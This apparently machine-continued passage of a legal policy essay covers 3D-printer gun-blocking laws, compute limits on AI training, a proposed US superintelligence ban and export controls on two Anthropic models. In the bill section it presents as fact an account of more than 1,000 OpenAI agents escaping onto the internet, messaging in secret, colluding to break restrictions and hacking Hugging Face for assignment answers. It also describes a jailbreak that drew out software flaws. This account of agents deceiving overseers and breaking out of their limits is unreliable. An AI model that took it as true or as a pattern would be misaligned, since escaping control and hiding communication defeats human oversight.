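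California enacted a similar law in September 2026, but its ban on selling 3D printers without blocking technology may never take effect. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published standards for this technology. If published standards show that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write its rules, and the sales ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published no such standards by July 2029, the department can stop checking. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that printers people already own are exempt.

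An earlier version of the bill would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology with intent to make guns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this would in effect criminalise open-source alternatives (Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*). The intent requirement weakens that objection, but legislators dropped the offence.

The software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. In ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an employee of Physna, which makes software for searching by shape, calls the technique mature. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, says in the same article that "it's not going to work".

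Software that blocks gun parts could also block lawful objects, since many gun parts resemble pipes and hooks, as Farrar points out in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Even a small error rate matters when nearly all print jobs are lawful. Suppose people send a million jobs to their 3D printers, and a hundred of them are gun parts. Software that catches 99 percent of gun parts and wrongly rejects 1 percent of everything else would block 99 gun parts and about 10,000 lawful objects, so about 99 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes.

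Stopping photocopiers from copying banknotes causes much less trouble than stopping machines from making gun parts, because there are few banknote designs and central banks make them recognisable. Designers have no reason to make a bracket look different from part of a gun, so software can mistake one for the other.

### Why a refusal is a restraint in advance

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes a supporter and an opponent describing the same feature of the bill. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored it, said the state's earlier laws had relied on "prohibition and deterrence", whereas this one offered "prevention". The California Rifle & Pistol Association, which opposed the bill, complained of "prior restraints".

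These are formally product rules that support ordinary criminal laws against making guns without a licence. But anyone using a printer with blocking software has to submit every design for approval, as Maryland's cinemas once had to submit every film. Under a criminal law alone, she could print a part she believes is legal and defend herself in court if prosecuted. If the software blocks the part, she can't print it, so no judge considers whether she was right. The software's decision can't depend on her reasons for printing it either. Neither state's statute provides for an appeal, whereas the Supreme Court in *Freedman* required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove his case.

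That doesn't make the printer laws unconstitutional. The doctrine of prior restraint protects communication, and printing a working pistol communicates very little. The committee noted that the blocked act would already be illegal in California, and that code that controls a printer is arguably functional, the distinction the Third Circuit drew in *Defense Distributed*. The committee still called it "a new step" to put a limiting device on machines that can make many things besides guns. A sculptor whose printer blocked a model of a pistol for an anti-war exhibition would have a much better First Amendment claim than a man who wanted a pistol. California exempts printers used exclusively for film props, but New York's statute has no such exception.

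Farrar reports fears that governments will extend the blocking to other objects, such as protest symbols or the printed whistles that people used at demonstrations against immigration raids. New York's law authorises a state library of gun files only, so officials could not add a whistle without new legislation. But once every printer contains the software, that legislation would be easy to carry out.

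The same method would be far more intrusive in a computer that runs AI models. To enforce the weapons-design ban, the computer would have to check its owner's questions, including any about her health, her marriage or her politics, whereas a printer checks shapes. Reporting suspicious questions to the police would expose her private thinking. Her privacy would be safer if the computer reported nothing, but state-required software would still control which questions she could pursue with the model. The EU's new rules on abuse images are milder because they require safeguards in the systems companies release, not in every computer that could run one.

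### When less computing is enough

Home computers can be exempt from the training ban only as long as training a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computation. A modern data-centre chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 7,900 years, or 7,900 chips about one year. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that many chips would cost about $250 million.

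Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a developer would need 1/216 as many operations (6 × 6 × 6 = 216), or about 37 chip-years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold improvement each year.

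| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold) | Chip-years (sixfold) | Chip-years (threefold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,320 | 2,640 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | 880 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 | 290 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 | 33 |

Thirty-seven H100s would cost about $1.2 million, which a small company could afford. Home computers would take longer to catch up, because a gaming card is slower than a data-centre chip and has less memory. The trend may also slow, because researchers often need large experiments to find better algorithms, and a ban on large runs would stop some of those experiments. But even at the slower estimated rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 27 in three years.

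If a legislature keeps its threshold at 10^26, the ban will therefore leave home computers alone, but after a few years it will no longer prevent the capability it was meant to stop. If the legislature lowers the threshold, officials will have to monitor clusters of a few dozen chips within three years at the faster rate, and perhaps single chips two years later. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt anyone could monitor them all and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

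Their treaty would restrict research that advances general AI, to keep the algorithms from improving. It would exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the limits on training last.

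This would spare the public, but the state would have to watch a small profession much more closely. It would also bring the state closer to regulating thought than the training ban does. A researcher can work out a better training algorithm on paper, so an inspector who asks about her work is asking about her ideas. Enforcing a limit on the size of training runs does not require such questions, but on these estimates the limit works for only a few years. A government that adopts one should therefore give it an expiry date and decide in advance what it will not do to extend it.

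## Would a US ban on dangerous AI models survive in court?

No American court has ruled on a ban on training or using a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the federal government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, but it lifted the restrictions before any court ruled on them. A much broader ban is before Congress.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. A system qualifies if it outperforms people at thinking in most fields, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered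 systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that leading models already do that, so the later wording is safer.

The bill also bans systems that might be a step toward superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, even if only the developer's own staff use it. According to Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the six include the capacity to:

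- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

When the sponsors announced the bill, they also named subverting shutdown commands as an ability they wanted to ban.

A person can commit the crime recklessly, which usually means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. A developer who trained a model despite suspecting that it would speed up AI research could therefore go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

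Separately, the bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

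The sponsors' main reason for the ban is that companies are losing control of their models. They cite an incident that became public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers to an assignment. The sponsors add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but have done little to keep those promises.

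Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.

Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw models people already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list of banned traits. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, because the pause has a compute threshold, but Schlangen is criticizing the separate ban on traits. That ban covers possession, so it could also apply to someone who keeps a downloaded open-weight model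 on a home computer, if she knew of a serious risk that it had one of the traits.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. (American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export".) The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it didn't know which of its customers were foreign (Masnick, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, 2026).

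The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used a series of prompts to make the model reveal security flaws in software, and Amazon had alerted the government. The government presumably reasoned that hackers abroad could do the same and exploit the flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws the researchers found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so requiring this would stop nearly all new releases.

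The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which fought the export rules on encryption in the 1990s, objected that code is speech and that the government had imposed the controls on Anthropic without clear and fair standards. The claim that code is speech fits this case poorly, because Bernstein wanted to publish source code for other cryptographers to read, whereas Anthropic's customers typed questions and read the answers without receiving any code. Anthropic would have done better to rely on its readers' rights, since the order directly cut off foreign nationals living in the United States, who also have First Amendment rights. The government could answer that it was restricting a hacking tool, even if people also used it to read other things.

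EFF's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. Other companies with similar models faced only a voluntary scheme for submitting them for security testing 30 days before release. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a court had issued a preliminary injunction against earlier sanctions on the company. Anthropic might have won by proving that the directive was further punishment, even if export controls on AI models are generally lawful. A constitutional claim would have mattered more than usual because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies.

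Masnick overstates what the Supreme Court allowed in *TikTok* when he blames the ruling for teaching the government that it can ban any technology by invoking national security. In that case, Congress had passed a statute, officials had negotiated with the company for two years, and the government gave the justices substantial public evidence. A letter without details would not have been enough by itself, though judges might have accepted much of what the government claimed once it supplied some evidence.

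The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the export controls, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

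The government had also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Such a request is harder to challenge in court than an order, because the company has to prove that officials coerced it.

### A licence for models and secrecy for research

Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, had already asked how such a law would fare in court. They consider requiring developers to get a licence to train a model, release its weights or offer it online, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. They also consider letting officials classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for bomb design. They think a licence requirement would probably survive, but that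 courts would presume classification unconstitutional and the government could defend it only with hard evidence.

Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. An architect's plans communicate ideas to engineers and builders, but the government can still regulate the building's lift shafts and fire exits. They think model weights can be regulated in the same way, since nobody discusses a model number by number. But they class training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them, read them and teach them in graduate courses. If a court decided that a model was also speech, they would add the *Freedman* safeguards to the licensing law: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

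The last of those safeguards conflicts with the kind of licence Mark and Scher propose, in which the company must demonstrate safety before it gets permission, as in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. A law can't make the company prove a model safe and also make the government prove it dangerous for the same decision. The government has the burden of proof if the model is speech. The company can be given that burden if the model is a product, but then the *Freedman* safeguards aren't needed. The regulator would also find it difficult to decide promptly, because it would want extensive tests, and Mark and Scher worry that agencies move more slowly than AI.

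The licence would also be more likely to survive at the training stage than at the publication stage, especially if the developer publishes the code and an explanatory paper along with the weights. At the training stage, the company could reasonably bear the burden of showing that its data centre is secure. Congress should write separate rules for the two stages, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force.

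Mark and Scher are mostly right about classified research. The Pentagon Papers standard requires direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and when they wrote in September 2025, nobody could point to destruction caused by AI. The government has more incidents to cite now, but it would still have to show what a particular paper would cause. A paper on faster training does harm only if somebody later uses the method to build a dangerous model. A court has restrained "born secret" research only once, in *Progressive*, where the weapon's destructive power was beyond doubt.

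The government has other ways to keep research secret. It can require secrecy from its own scientists and contractors as a condition of their work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, even if he developed it with his own money. Neither power would stop a company's researchers from publishing a better algorithm on their website. The licence would gradually weaken as these algorithms brought dangerous runs below its threshold.

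### Four ways to draft a ban

Congress could aim at the same danger with quite different wording:

- **A flat threshold.** Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^26 operations. This is the training ban.
- **A licence.** Nobody may carry out such a run without a licence, which an agency must grant within a fixed time if the developer meets published standards for security and testing.
- **A capability rule.** Nobody may develop or possess a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, or that has some other listed ability.
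- **An output rule.** Nobody may offer a model that gives users instructions for making a mass-casualty weapon.

| Draft | Does the First Amendment apply? | Content-neutral? | Main problem of fit | Too vague? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat threshold | Disputed | Yes | Misses strong models from smaller runs | No |
| Licence | Disputed | Yes, if officials ignore a model's opinions | Delays safe models too | Only if the standards are loose |
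| Capability rule | Depends on the ability | Depends on the ability | Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do | Yes, as worded |
| Output rule | Probably, because users read the answers | No | Blocks legitimate science | At the edges |

If a company challenged a flat threshold on training, a judge could assume for the sake of argument that training is expressive, as the Supreme Court did with the ownership of TikTok, and apply intermediate scrutiny. Under *O'Brien*, the government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. Preventing a model from breaking into computers or evading its operators fits that requirement, because the model could do such harm without telling anyone anything. But if Congress justified the ban mainly by the harm a model could do through what it tells people, such as how to make a nerve agent, the company could argue that the real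 target was information and ask for strict scrutiny.

The ban fits its purpose poorly. By Kaplan's account, it would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Yet it would stop a weather model that needed a larger run. The government could reply that developers can calculate the number of operations before a run begins, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on it would probably slow the strongest companies even if it didn't stop them.

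That reply should be good enough for now under intermediate scrutiny, since the law need not solve the whole problem, but it would probably fail under strict scrutiny. A court would ask why Congress had left so many dangerous models legal, and why it had not simply required tests. The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders bill would cover more of those dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, starts at 10^26 operations but would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket. That would help the government show a court that the rule keeps up with the technology. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that the bill's minimum fine would be $1 million for each day of a violation.

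A licence requirement is narrower than a flat ban because a developer with good security can still go ahead. The Sanders bill's version has an unusual weakness because its initial pause has no fixed end. A president who disliked the new department could keep the pause in place by leaving its posts empty. That is bad policy but probably constitutional if training is conduct. If training is expression, the pause has the same defect as Maryland's film board, which also had no deadline.

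Of the drafts, the capability rule comes closest to targeting the actual danger, but the Sanders bill shows how hard it is to word. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen thinks people could argue over whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The phrase "could lead to" is worse, because a developer would have to predict the path to a technology nobody has built. Better memory or cheaper chips could lead to superintelligence. A judge might save the definition by limiting it to the six listed traits.

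The Supreme Court explained how strictly to judge vague wording in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a licence to sell drug paraphernalia. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, since companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator, and less in a law that carries criminal penalties or threatens free speech. They also tolerate more if the law requires a guilty state of mind. The Sanders bill carries prison sentences, so a court would judge its wording strictly. Its recklessness requirement would help only a little, because a developer must know of a risk to be reckless, and he can't tell whether he is taking that risk if he can't tell what the trait is.

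The First Amendment would also apply differently to each trait. Hacking into a computer is conduct, but people deceive each other mostly with words. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to deny false statements protection merely because they are false. A model that can write convincing lies for a character in a novel, or bluff at poker, has some capacity to deceive. A court could remove deception from the law and keep the other traits, provided that the rest of the law still worked and Congress would have wanted to keep it.

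Congress could remove most of the vagueness by specifying a test. For example, an agency could publish a set of protected computer networks, and a developer whose model broke into more than a stated number of them would have to stop, secure the weights and report the result. The crime would be continuing after the model failed the test, which is fairer than punishing someone for training a model whose abilities they could not have known. A compute threshold could still determine who has to run the test. Such a law would not restrict large weather models, but it would still miss a dangerous model from a small training run unless the threshold were lowered as algorithms improved.

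**The output rule.** Mark and Scher argue that stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions is "more akin to banning conduct than banning speech". After they wrote, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Colorado's talk therapy law in *Chiles v. Salazar*, so theirs is now much harder to make. Their fallback argument is better. They accept that strict scrutiny might apply and rely on *Holder*, where the government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. They add that narrow tailoring doesn't have to be perfect, as the Court held in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) when it upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. Unlike Colorado's law, a rule against weapon instructions also doesn't favor one side of a debate.

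The drafters should not make a company liable for every dangerous answer. If Anthropic is right that no model can yet fully resist jailbreaks, nobody could release a model under such a rule without risking liability, and users would lose all the lawful answers along with the dangerous ones. The Supreme Court struck down the Los Angeles booksellers' ordinance in *Smith v. California* for much the same reason. A duty to use reasonable safeguards against a specific list of weapons would have a far better chance of surviving in court. It would still have to give toxicologists and vaccine researchers some way to get answers, because their legitimate questions often concern the same substances.

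### Asking a model about weapons

The weapons-design ban targets the person who asks for a design, whether or not a company is involved. Federal law already makes it a crime to develop a chemical or biological weapon or to attempt to do so. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it, which courts distinguish from mere preparation.

Suppose a man asks a model on his laptop how to make a nerve agent. If he means to use it and has bought the ingredients and set up a laboratory, prosecutors can use his questions as evidence of an attempt and don't need the ban. If he has written in his diary that he will poison his office but has bought nothing, he is probably still preparing. If he has no plan to hurt anyone, he is only inquiring, perhaps because he is a chemist, is writing a novel or watched a documentary. He may type the same words in all three cases, so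 the question alone doesn't show which case applies.

The case of Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, shows that a jury can mistake exploring an idea for planning to act on it. Valle talked to strangers on a fetish website about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. He also searched online for ways to subdue victims and wrote a "blueprint" for abducting one woman. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and in *United States v. Valle* (2015) the Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one, because the prosecution had not proved that he was doing more than fantasising. No kidnapping took place, and the dates he and his correspondents had agreed on for kidnappings passed without anyone mentioning them.

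Congress could still make some preparation a crime. Since 1999 it has been illegal to teach somebody how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction while intending that the information be used for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the learner intends to use it that way. A similar law could punish a learner who uses a model to design such a weapon and intends to attack people with it. That law would probably survive, because the intent requirement would exclude chemists and novelists, which removes most of the overbreadth, and because the state would be punishing a step in a planned killing. But prosecutors should have to prove intent with evidence besides the person's questions to the model, such as messages, purchases or a chosen target. Otherwise a jury could convict someone who asked frightening questions only out of curiosity.

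The weapons-design ban as worded applies whatever the user intends to do with the answer. If a court held that using a model this way is non-expressive conduct, the ban would easily pass rational-basis review. But the user is reading about a subject that the government has singled out, so a court could well apply strict scrutiny. The government would have a compelling interest in preventing mass murder, but it would have difficulty explaining why it could not achieve nearly as much by punishing people with violent intentions, requiring safeguards from companies and controlling the sale of dangerous materials.

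The government's best answer is that a complete, working design is dangerous in anyone's hands, because a curious person may later decide to use it, or someone may steal her laptop. The government could therefore limit the ban to detailed instructions that a novice could follow, and exempt approved laboratories. That would protect general scientific questions, but the ban would still cover a woman who obtains such a design out of curiosity and shows it to nobody. *Progressive*, a trial court decision, would give the government good authority to forbid her to pass it on. To imprison her for having worked it out, the government would need a court to go further than Judge Warren did in that case.
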